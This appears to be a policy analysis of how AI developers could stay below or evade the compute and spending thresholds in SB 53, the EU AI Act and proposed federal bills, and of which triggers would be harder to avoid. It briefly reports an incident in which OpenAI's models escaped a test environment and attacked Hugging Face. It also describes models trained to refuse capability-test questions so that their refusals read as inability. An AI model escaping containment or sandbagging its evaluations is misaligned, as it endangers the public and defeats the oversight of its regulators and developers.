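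At 40% utilisation, 760 such chips would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so customer checks at that level would easily pick up anyone renting enough chips for a frontier run. But the rule is meant to limit Chinese access to chips, so it doesn't cover what customers train, and it doesn't currently apply to data centres in the United States.

A developer might spread its work over several cloud companies so that no single one sees the whole run. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting up bank deposits, and argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that it is probably detectable from what cloud companies can observe. But someone would have to combine different companies' observations, and none of the frontier AI laws gives a regulator that job.

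#### Training on scattered hardware

Cluster maps rely on the assumption that frontier training needs large data centres. Rahman tested this assumption with a simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026). He concludes that a determined developer could exceed existing compute thresholds while keeping its hardware at many separate sites, each below every proposed reporting threshold. This would cost much more than ordinary training, which makes it commercially unattractive at present. Rahman expects the gap in enforcement to grow as distributed training methods improve.

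His conclusion depends on a large extrapolation. The biggest published run of this kind used far less compute than the largest ones he simulated, and he considers the exact figures above 10^26 very uncertain. He is more confident that such training is possible than he is about its cost or the quality of the resulting models.

This would be evasion rather than avoidance, because a developer above the threshold has the same duties wherever it keeps its chips. A developer would gain little from the extra expense in the three states, because their frontier laws don't require anyone to register clusters. The study matters more for future laws that rely on registration. Rahman proposes tracking chips individually, rewarding or protecting whistleblowers, and inspecting suspicious sites.

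#### Whistleblowers

Employees can provide evidence that is hard to get from outside. An engineer who worked on the example run would know that utilisation was 46% and might have the message in which a manager asked for a lower number. Erben and colleagues recommend protected reporting channels for staff at both developers and cloud companies. The AI Act already applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act.

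SB 53's own whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out the engineers who run the training cluster. Those engineers would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that they are disclosing a violation. That standard helps because an employee may know that a training run was very large without being able to prove that it passed 10^26 operations.

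### Can officials investigate a company that denies being covered?

**The European Commission** is in the strongest position to check. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require corrective measures and impose fines. These powers usually cover a company that denies having a model with systemic risk, because it is still a provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission can fine it for false or incomplete answers even if its model is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

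The Commission also doesn't always have to prove the compute total, because an evaluation can show that a model meets the capability test instead. A provider that wrongly fails to notify the Commission doesn't delay its legal duties, because they begin when the model meets the condition, not when the Commission makes its decision.

The Commission can learn about a suspicious model from its scientific panel or from companies that build on the model, which have a right to complain. It plans to work cooperatively and in stages, and says that providers outside its code of practice may receive more requests for information. Its powers are weakest against a company that says it has never placed the model on the EU market, or that the model isn't general-purpose. The Commission would have to contest that claim before the company's duties as a provider applied.

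**State attorneys general** can obtain a developer's records through the court once they sue, but they need enough evidence to bring the lawsuit. They could get that evidence with subpoenas issued beforehand. US courts have long held that a company can't refuse to hand over records merely because it denies that a law covers it. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers argued that the federal wage law didn't apply to them, and the Supreme Court held that labour officials could demand their records to find out whether it did.

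That case concerned a federal agency, and each state has its own rules. California's Government Code lets state department heads subpoena records on matters within their jurisdiction, and in 1961 the state's Supreme Court allowed the attorney general to use this power before filing a lawsuit. New York's attorney general can issue subpoenas to investigate repeated or persistent illegality in business, and might argue that each missing report is a separate violation. In Illinois, the attorney general's best-known subpoena power comes from the consumer-fraud statute, and a developer would probably dispute that a missing AI report falls under it.

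An attorney general may have the power to investigate but little reason to use it. If the developer has less than $500 million in revenue, most civil penalties in these laws don't apply to it, so a long dispute over its compute might only lead to it having to publish a short transparency report. An attorney general has much more to gain from a case against a large company, but a large company can also afford to fight the subpoena. It's also unclear whether lying publicly about compute is a violation, because the state laws prohibit false statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer could argue that an operation count is not such a statement.

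**Illinois's audits**, which start in 2028, won't find companies that deny being covered, because only large frontier developers need an auditor and a company that thinks it is below the threshold won't hire one. An auditor might notice that a covered developer had left another model off its list, but only if they check compute totals as well as whether the developer follows its framework.

### How accurate could a compute audit be?

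CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has pointed out that compute has no generally accepted equivalent of the accounting standards that financial auditors use, and that even divisions of the same company may record it differently. The Commission's annex now gives EU providers a common definition, but lets them choose their own method within the 30% margin.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes much more detailed records. A company would log each job's chip-hours, chip type, user and time, plus the code and data for research jobs. It would then classify each job by whether it makes AI models more capable, publish the share of compute in each category about every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check the figures. The aim is to verify that a company has slowed its research by moving compute to other uses.

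Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They claim that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under such pressure. They worry most about work done on computers outside the company's own accounts and about capability research labelled as something else, either of which could happen without anyone deliberately lying.

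Dean and Larsen are measuring how a company divides up all its compute, so an audit with an error of only 6% can still miss a frontier model. If a company has 500,000 chips, 6% of them is 30,000, enough for the entire 1.2 × 10^26 run in the earlier example. A 6% error in measuring one model's training compute would matter less, since it would leave only runs very close to the threshold in doubt.

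The logs would be more useful than the published shares. An auditor could add up all the jobs that contributed to a model and compare the total with the threshold, which is much harder to do from a company's summary. Dean and Larsen propose putting the disclosures first in companies' SB 53 frameworks and later in a channel with stronger liability, such as financial reports. The first step would reach only large frontier developers, which SB 53 already covers.

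### Confidentiality and security

Developers can reasonably object to detailed reports, because the parameter-based method needs the size of the model and of its training data, which many developers keep secret from competitors. The hardware-based method reveals less, which is partly why Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation. But they also want providers to report both estimates so that one can be checked against the other. A regulator that asked only for the hardware-based estimate would protect more of the developer's secrets but lose that check.

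Itemised reports could also help spies and thieves. A report describing a model's architecture, the training methods that worked and the location of the machines would be valuable to a rival government, and a regulator may protect it less well than the developer does. Early notices are also a commercial risk, because they can reveal a model months before its release. Cloud companies object that they promised their customers confidentiality. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and security information, but that information could still be stolen.

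Very detailed logs may not help the regulator much. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so a complete set of logs would be enormous and full of interruptions. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster. Chips that record their own work in a tamper-resistant way could eventually replace much of this paperwork, but the technology doesn't exist yet.

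These objections are strongest against routinely sending everything to the government. A compute total rounded to two digits gives a competitor little help, and a developer could submit one for every model above, say, half the threshold while keeping the underlying logs on its own premises for a fixed number of years. If the total looked doubtful, an inspector could examine the logs there and report only whether the model was above the threshold. The developer in the example would then have to falsify its token counts and utilisation records as well as its declaration, and several engineers could notice.

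## Is there evidence that developers arrange their affairs around thresholds?

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that an AI developer has arranged its training or corporate structure to stay outside a frontier AI law. This is weak reassurance, because most of the data that would reveal such behaviour don't exist.

The usual statistical sign that developers are avoiding a threshold is bunching, which here means unusually many models just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations and unusually few just above. Bunching is more convincing if it appears only after a law is proposed and moves when the threshold moves. For a single company, the best evidence would be an internal document, such as a memo that limits a training run to 9.5 × 10^25 operations and gives SB 53 as the reason. A corporate change, such as moving a half-trained model to a new subsidiary with the same staff, could also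 count if nothing else explained it. xAI's merger with X doesn't qualify, because it had obvious commercial motives and put more revenue into xAI's corporate group.

### What Epoch AI's counts can reveal

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it believes took less, though it can't rule out that they reached that figure. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude figure is speculative, and Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of open and closed models gives no estimate for that model. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run.

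These estimates show no bunching below the state threshold. The list has no model between GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, and Claude Opus 4. At the EU threshold, six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, just above the level a developer would have stayed below to avoid the systemic-risk duties. One of them is Mistral Large, from a French company that knew about the AI Act. However, Mistral released it in February 2024, months before the act entered into force, and Epoch inferred its compute from its training cost.

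A group of models with lower compute estimates looks more suspicious. Epoch's comparison includes eight open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and January 2026, with estimates between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies that release open models have a particular reason to stay below 10^25, since models with systemic risk lose the EU's open-source exemptions.

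However, a developer trying only to avoid the threshold could have used almost twice as much compute. Most of these companies are Chinese and have limited access to advanced chips, and models of this size are cheaper for customers to run. These reasons are probably enough to explain the cluster, though the estimates can't rule out European law as an additional motive.

#### Why bunching would be hard to see

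Suppose several developers each stop a training run at exactly 9 × 10^25 operations, just below a threshold of 10^26. The estimates in Epoch AI's database would be scattered on both sides of the threshold. The most reliable ones, labelled "Confident", are accurate to within a factor of three, so Epoch's figure for each run could be anywhere from 3 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26. A "Speculative" estimate can be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction.

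Developers are also disclosing less about their models. Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index found in 2026 that frontier laboratories had stopped reporting how many parameters their models have. Epoch's comparison gives no compute figures for the leading closed models of 2026.

When a developer doesn't publish enough information, Epoch often estimates a model's compute from its benchmark results. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A bigger problem for detecting avoidance is that the method will overestimate the compute of a model whose developer kept compute low and made up for it with distillation. It would therefore tend to miss the models a regulator most wants to find.

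There are also very few models near the state threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that between about 10 and 80 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, depending on the scenario. Even with perfect data, it would be hard to tell whether three models fell just below the threshold by chance.

Comparing the number of models above a threshold with a forecast wouldn't reliably show whether developers are avoiding it either, because the forecast range is wide. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If 20 developers avoided the threshold, the total could still fall well within that range.

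The European Commission has better data because providers must report compute figures for models above 10^25 FLOP. It could look for a gap just above the threshold, but it receives no such reports on models just below it. To get those figures, it would have to use its power to request providers' records.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Even a well-measured fall in training compute doesn't prove avoidance. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California legislature. The model probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, whereas each previous generation of GPT had used far more than the one before. Someone looking for avoidance might have concluded that OpenAI was keeping its new flagship below 10^26 operations.

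Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives technical and commercial explanations instead. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for later training. New methods for training reasoning models then made the later stage much more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that a developer could use them to get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

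Epoch gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to refine. With the new methods, a developer could spend the same $2 million refining a model that cost $20 million to pre-train and get equal performance, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch argues that this would have taken too many experiments and too much time while competitors were gaining on OpenAI. Epoch analyst Josh You told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI therefore had a strong commercial reason to try a different approach, regardless of the law.

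Epoch's own estimates don't show the fall it claims in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Its list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while its later comparison puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and labels that figure speculative. The difference is far smaller than the possible error. Epoch also limits its claim to the final training run. It thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

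### Cases under SB 53 and the EU AI Act

There is no documented or publicly alleged case of a developer avoiding a threshold under either law. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but the suit concerns the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

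California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint seeks civil penalties and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. None of the three reports mentions SB 53 or a dispute about thresholds.

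If these claims succeed, the suit will still reduce what a developer gains by staying below 10^26 operations. Neither claim depends on a compute or revenue threshold, so California could bring similar ones against a company outside SB 53. No court has ruled on either claim yet.

In Europe, the Commission made its first formal requests for information from model providers in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety and security and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. Providers of general-purpose models must publish these summaries whether their training compute is above or below 10^25 FLOP, so these requests don't suggest that anyone is avoiding the higher threshold.

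It is too early to infer much from the absence of cases. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office began enforcement only on 2 August. So far, the visible effort has gone into changing the thresholds. For example, California's legislature raised its revenue threshold to address opponents' concerns.

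### What firms do near other thresholds

Economists have much better data on employers, listed companies and banks than on AI developers. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and share profits with staff. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to compare the distribution of firm sizes with the smooth one their model predicts without the rules. They found far more firms just below 50 employees than the model predicts, and fewer just above.

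From the size of this distortion, they estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Their estimate of the cost to the whole economy is less certain, ranging from 1.3% of GDP if wages can fall freely to 3.4% if wages are partly rigid.

Some of the bunching may come from firms under-reporting their headcounts. Askenazy and colleagues (2022), in *Do French Companies Under-Report Their Workforce at 49 Employees to Get Around the Law?*, found a much weaker effect in social-security records than in the tax data, where firms report their own headcounts. Many firms had apparently hired the extra workers and left them out of the tax declaration. AI regulators who relied on developers' own compute figures could easily mistake under-reporting for a real decision to stay below the threshold, since a cluster of reports at 9 × 10^25 FLOP might come from developers who used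 more compute than they declared.

Some rules for US listed companies are somewhat like the duties in the frontier AI laws. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) examined disclosure and governance rules that apply once the value of a company's shares held by outside investors passes a threshold. One of these rules requires an outside auditor to check the company's financial controls. Companies bunched below several of the thresholds, and the study used that bunching to estimate the total cost of the rules at 4.1% of the median company's market value.

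For a company worth $500 million, 4.1% would be about $20 million. The percentage should be much lower for a laboratory worth hundreds of billions, because the cost of writing reports and hiring auditors doesn't grow in proportion to a company's value. The estimate is also based on companies near the thresholds, and extending it to companies further away requires assumptions about how costs change.

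US banks face similar incentives. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, banks with more than $10 billion in assets became subject to extra supervision and a cap on debit-card fees, and those above $50 billion had stricter duties. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) found that banks clustered just below these thresholds, and used this pattern to estimate that the rules' cost was substantial but significantly lower than banks had claimed. The method measures everything a bank loses by crossing a threshold, so it can count lost card fees as a cost of compliance.

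These studies show that disclosure and supervision alone can change what companies do. They also rely on hundreds or thousands of firms that can stay near a threshold for years. A French manufacturer can remain profitable with 49 employees for a decade, but a laboratory that stayed at 9 × 10^25 operations for that long would almost certainly stop being a frontier laboratory.

### Nvidia's chips for China

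The closest case to AI involves one company that openly designed products to fit a threshold. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions at once:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- Its processing score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the values being processed.

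Nvidia's A100 chip performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992. It also exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second, just enough for the rule to cover it. By November, Nvidia was producing a version for China, the A800, with the data rate cut to 400 gigabytes per second and the processing speed unchanged. The company said the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control". In 2023 it modified its faster H100 chip in the same way and sold it as the H800.

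The lower data rate matters when thousands of chips work on one model, because they constantly exchange results. But engineers can partly work around it by having chips calculate while they wait for data. The restriction was meant to limit China's ability to train advanced models, but Chinese developers could still train them on the chips it allowed. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

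On 17 October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the data-rate condition. A data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data, and a second test covered smaller chips with a lot of processing power for their area. The table shows how this affected Nvidia's products.

| Chip | Data rate (gigabytes per second) | Processing score | Licence needed under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
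|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the 2023 rule, which set a threshold of 2,400 for chips of this kind. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But the government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, and it began granting licences that summer.

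The Nvidia case is much stronger evidence than bunching because the company said what the new chips were for. It also shows how quickly a developer can avoid a threshold when it can change the measured number without losing much of what customers want. Nvidia had a compliant chip in production about a month after the rule, while the government took a year to change the rule.

But Nvidia had far more to gain from staying under a threshold than an AI developer has today. China had been providing 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue, and a chip above the limits could be shut out of that market. A frontier developer that crosses 10^26 operations can still sell its model but has to publish documents about it. Regulators can also test a chip to check its specifications, whereas a model's training compute leaves no clear trace in the finished model.

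### What is avoidance worth to an AI developer?

A rough calculation shows who might gain. Suppose a large frontier developer saves $10 million a year in staff, evaluations and legal work by staying outside the state laws. Avoidance pays only if the weaker model costs it less than that. The share of revenue at which the two are equal is

break-even loss = yearly saving ÷ yearly revenue from the model

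For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a $10 million saving is 0.1% of revenue. If cutting compute would lower its sales by more than that, the company would do better to comply. The table repeats the calculation for smaller developers and for a stricter law. The savings are assumed for illustration, not measured.

| Developer and law | Yearly revenue | Saving from avoidance | Break-even loss of revenue |
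|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory, present duties | $10 billion | $10 million | 0.1% |
| Laboratory just above the revenue threshold, present duties | $600 million | $10 million | 1.7% |
| Small laboratory, lighter duties only | $50 million | $0.5 million | 1% |
| Large laboratory, strict audits and a four-week wait before release | $10 billion | $97 million | 1% |
| Laboratory just above the revenue threshold, same strict law | $600 million | $25 million | 4.1% |

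The last two rows assume that compliance costs $20 million a year, that the developer releases one model a year, and that it loses a tenth of its sales during the four-week wait. At $10 billion in revenue, the wait alone costs about $77 million. The calculation treats lost revenue as lost profit. If the developer would have spent half of that revenue on running the model, the break-even percentages for the first three rows would double.

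Leading laboratories currently have little reason to avoid the laws. A laboratory that did so would have a noticeably weaker model and would save only a very small part of its revenue. The saving is probably less than $10 million, because these laboratories already do much of the work the laws require. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect. Customers and investors want these companies to have the best models, so a laboratory that kept its training runs small would have to explain why it was falling behind. It would also have to keep every model it trains below the threshold.

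The incentive to stay below a compute threshold is stronger for a company whose model would otherwise finish just above it. Stopping at 9.6 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 would reduce quality too little for customers to notice, so even a modest saving on compliance would make it worthwhile. Companies with revenue between a few hundred million and a billion dollars are the most likely to do this, because a fixed compliance cost takes up more of their budget than it would for a larger company, and fewer journalists and researchers follow what they train.

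Compliance costs are also only part of what a developer might want to avoid. California can penalise a large developer for departing from its own safety framework, and a company may value the freedom to change its practices quietly more than the money it would save on compliance staff. In the EU, staying below 10^25 FLOP also removes the risk of fines for breaking the systemic-risk duties.

Stricter laws would give developers more reason to avoid being covered, but some duties would matter much more than others. A large laboratory will easily afford Illinois's yearly audits, unless the auditors find problems that are expensive to fix. A requirement to wait for approval before releasing a model would be a much stronger reason, because a few weeks' delay can cost a large laboratory more than years of audit fees. Developers would gain the most from avoiding a law that could block a release altogether.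 Such a law would put them in a position much more like Nvidia's.

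## Would a different trigger be harder to avoid?

Legislators could also change the trigger, meaning the fact that brings a company or model under the law. They could use a company's spending, a model's measured abilities, a compute threshold backed by designation, or several triggers at once. Each would block some of the ways to avoid the present laws (training just below the threshold, distilling, and dividing the work) but not others.

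### Regulating the company by its spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the companies that build the most powerful models rather than the individual models. Such a law would cover a company once its total spending on AI research, or on computing, passed a set amount. They argue that much of the risk depends on how the whole company operates, including how well it protects its secrets and how it uses models internally. They also think reasoning models have made training compute a less reliable guide to capability.

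A trigger based on a company's total compute works well against a rich company that keeps each model just below 10^26 operations. If the company trained ten models with 9 × 10^25 operations each, its total would be 9 × 10^26. The total is also easier to check than each model's compute, because the regulator doesn't have to work out which jobs on a cluster contributed to which model.

A company covered in this way also can't avoid the law by distilling its models, provided its duties extend to the student models. But a company that isn't covered and cheaply distils someone else's model stays below any spending threshold high enough to exempt start-ups.

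An annual spending threshold of $1 billion would be harder, though not impossible, to avoid by dividing the work. A company that spends $1.2 billion a year would have to move more than $200 million of that to a partner it doesn't control. Under a compute threshold for each model, it might only have to hand over a half-trained model.

A spending threshold alone would let a developer do a lot of training without reaching it. On the earlier assumptions about hardware and rental prices, 10^26 operations cost about $125 million. A laboratory that spent $900 million a year could afford a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, at $625 million, and stay below a $1 billion threshold. The present state laws would impose at least their lighter duties on that laboratory. As computing got cheaper, developers could do even more training while staying below the threshold.

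#### The FRONTIER Act's spending test

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Congress has not passed, keeps the compute threshold and adds a spending test. A developer must first train, or begin to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a large frontier developer if, together with its affiliates, it also had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A third tier, for very large developers, requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

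The bill measures both amounts on the first day of each month, which nearly removes the delay in the states' calendar-year test. In the earlier example, a laboratory earned $50 million in 2026 and released a large model in March 2027, nine months before the state laws would treat it as large. Under the federal test it would already be large in March if it had spent $1 billion on AI by then. It would have to publish a safety framework within 90 days of first qualifying or within a year of the bill becoming law, whichever was later.

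An earlier House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, set a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a Canary Institute post, says a laboratory with plenty of capital but no revenue would have had no obligations under that draft. It calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, and says the FRONTIER Act fixes it.

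The fix is only partial. Such a laboratory would now have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it would not be a *large* developer, because that requires both spending and revenue. With too little revenue, it could spend $3 billion and still have no duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. Interest might count as revenue, and $3 billion in the bank earns $120 million a year at 4%, but the bill doesn't define gross revenue.

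The spending definition is harder to manipulate. It counts amounts "paid or incurred" however the company treats them in its accounts, so writing off the cost of chips over several years doesn't delay when the spending counts. But it includes money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer just below $1 billion could cross the threshold by doing more safety testing. It is also unclear how to value computing that an investor supplies in exchange for shares.

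Read literally, the definition of an affiliate leaves out a parent that owns its laboratory directly, because it covers only a company that controls another, or is controlled by another, "through an intermediary". This is probably a drafting mistake, since the state definitions cover both direct and indirect control, but a developer could try to rely on the literal reading.

### Measuring what the model can do

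A capability trigger applies to a model that can do something dangerous, such as give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, however much compute it took to train. Supporters see this as the most direct approach, because compute and spending matter only as signs of capability. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, uses a compute threshold but says a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models come to need less compute to train.

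In principle, none of the three ways around a compute threshold works against this trigger. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, a distilled student, and a model trained by five companies in turn would all take the same test. If several companies helped train a model, the law must still specify who has the duties.

A developer could make a test-based trigger easier to avoid by running the test several times and reporting only the lowest score. Suppose a law covers models that answer at least 50% of certain dangerous questions correctly, and the test has 200 questions. A model that would average 52% over many tests has about a 26% chance of scoring below 50% on any one of them. If its developer runs the test three times, with new questions each time, the lowest score has about a 60% chance of being below 50%.

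A developer could also test the model without the tools that customers will give it, or train it to refuse test questions and report the refusals as inability. The regulator would have to specify how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities, and should preferably choose the testers itself. Even honest tests can miss abilities that users discover months later.

A test result may also come too late, because the developer may already have used the model internally or had its weights stolen. Developers also have a reason not to test, so the law must require testing. That requirement needs its own trigger, because testing every small model would be expensive and mostly pointless.

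As introduced in February 2024, SB 1047 included a version of a capability trigger, which covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The trigger would have kept pace with better algorithms, but a developer would have had to predict its model's performance and compare it with a standard that few models had reached. The legislature later removed the wording.

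The EU's capability test compares a model with the most advanced models, so a developer that stays well behind them can remain outside it, even if its model would have been at the frontier two years earlier and is no less dangerous now.

### Using compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators can use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, because it tracks capability and risk reasonably well and developers can measure it before training. They think compute alone should not determine which safety measures a developer must take.

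Hooker (2024), then head of the AI company Cohere's non-profit research laboratory, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B despite having 8 billion parameters to Falcon's 180 billion. Llama 3 8B also used about a fifth as much training compute. Estimated from published token counts as 6 × parameters × training tokens, the totals are about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama 3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B.

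Hooker would have regulators combine compute with other measures of risk, and replace fixed thresholds with ones that move as models change.

These two positions are closer than they seem. Hooker's example shows that compute ranks models poorly, but a filter doesn't have to rank them, because the second stage can exempt a weak model that used a lot of compute. However, the second stage never assesses capable models that fall below the compute threshold. Training below the threshold and distillation both produce such models, so a filter needs another way to cover them.

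#### Designation in the EU

The EU AI Act has a trigger that requires no minimum amount of compute. Besides models with high-impact capabilities, Article 51 covers any general-purpose model that the European Commission finds to have equivalent capabilities or impact. Article 52 lets the Commission make this finding on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

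Annex XIII lists the criteria that the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, including unusual ones such as biological sequences;
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
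- the model's reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end users.

The last two criteria matter for distillation because they allow the Commission to consider a model's reach. A small student model might score too low for the capability test but run on millions of phones. Having 10,000 business users supports a finding on only one of the seven criteria, so it does not automatically lead to a model being classified as having systemic risk.

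A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but no sooner than six months after the decision, and it must give new and detailed reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. In the first reported uses of its enforcement powers, in August 2026, the Commission requested information from providers and did not designate any models.

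The Commission can designate a model trained at 9 × 10^24 FLOP or distilled from a larger one, but it has to notice the model first, because the provider has no duty to notify it. Designation helps less when several companies divide the work, because the duties apply only to a provider, and under the one-third rule the last company to train the model may not count as one.

Designation also depends on trust in the official who uses it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI made a related point in October 2026 about rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers. He thought it could make sense to limit them if one feared that a president would use them against a company he disliked (reproduced in thezvi, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). A power to name individual models carries a similar risk. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal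 reduce that risk, but they also slow the regulator down.

### Making any one trigger enough

Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either one. If passing either threshold triggered the requirements, a developer would have to stay below both to avoid them.

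Anthropic has proposed one law that would cover companies meeting either of two thresholds and another that requires them to meet both a compute threshold and a financial one. Its 2025 transparency proposal would have covered companies with roughly $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Its 2026 framework requires a model above 10^25 FLOP and either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

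The table compares these tests with a hypothetical rule that covers a developer if it has a model above 10^26 operations, spends $1 billion a year on AI research, or has a model officially found to have a dangerous capability. It assumes that each developer's yearly figures stay the same for three years and that no developer has affiliates.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's 2026 framework | Any one of three |
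|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revenue, $1.2 billion research spending, model of 5 × 10^26 | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Covered | Covered |
| $10 billion AI revenue, $5 billion spending, no model above 9 × 10^25 | No duties | No duties | Covered | Covered |
| $300 million revenue, $600 million spending, model of 1.5 × 10^26 | Lighter duties | Heavier duties | Not covered | Covered |
| $20 million revenue, $50 million spending, model of 1.2 × 10^25 | No duties | No duties | Not covered | Only after a finding |
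| Same start-up, but with a distilled model of 4.5 × 10^24 | No duties | No duties | Not covered | Only after a finding |

The second developer gains most from the current laws, and a spending trigger would cover it even if it stopped every run below the compute threshold. Only a capability finding can cover the distiller in the last row. If two independent companies divide the work so that each stays below the compute and spending thresholds, a capability trigger can still cover the finished model, but the compute and spending triggers can't unless the law adds the companies' figures together.

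Every trigger will misclassify some companies. A spending trigger alone would make a car maker a frontier developer if it spent $2 billion a year on driving software, even if it never built a general-purpose model. The law could exclude the car maker by also requiring that a company have trained a general-purpose model above some low compute level. Developers could then avoid the law by staying below that level, though a leading laboratory would find it much harder to stay under 10^25 operations than under 10^26.

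Lawmakers could also limit the burden by attaching only a small duty to each trigger, such as telling the regulator about the model, and reserving audits for developers that also meet a second condition. A company covered by mistake would then only have to file a short form, instead of setting up a compliance department.

### Would a lower compute threshold cover start-ups?

The main dispute about scope in late 2026 was over a draft federal bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* cites a 16 October Politico report that Anthropic had been privately showing the draft to members of Congress. The bill would require testing, transparency and independent evaluation, and would let a federal judge halt a model that posed an imminent risk of very large harm. It would also override some state laws.

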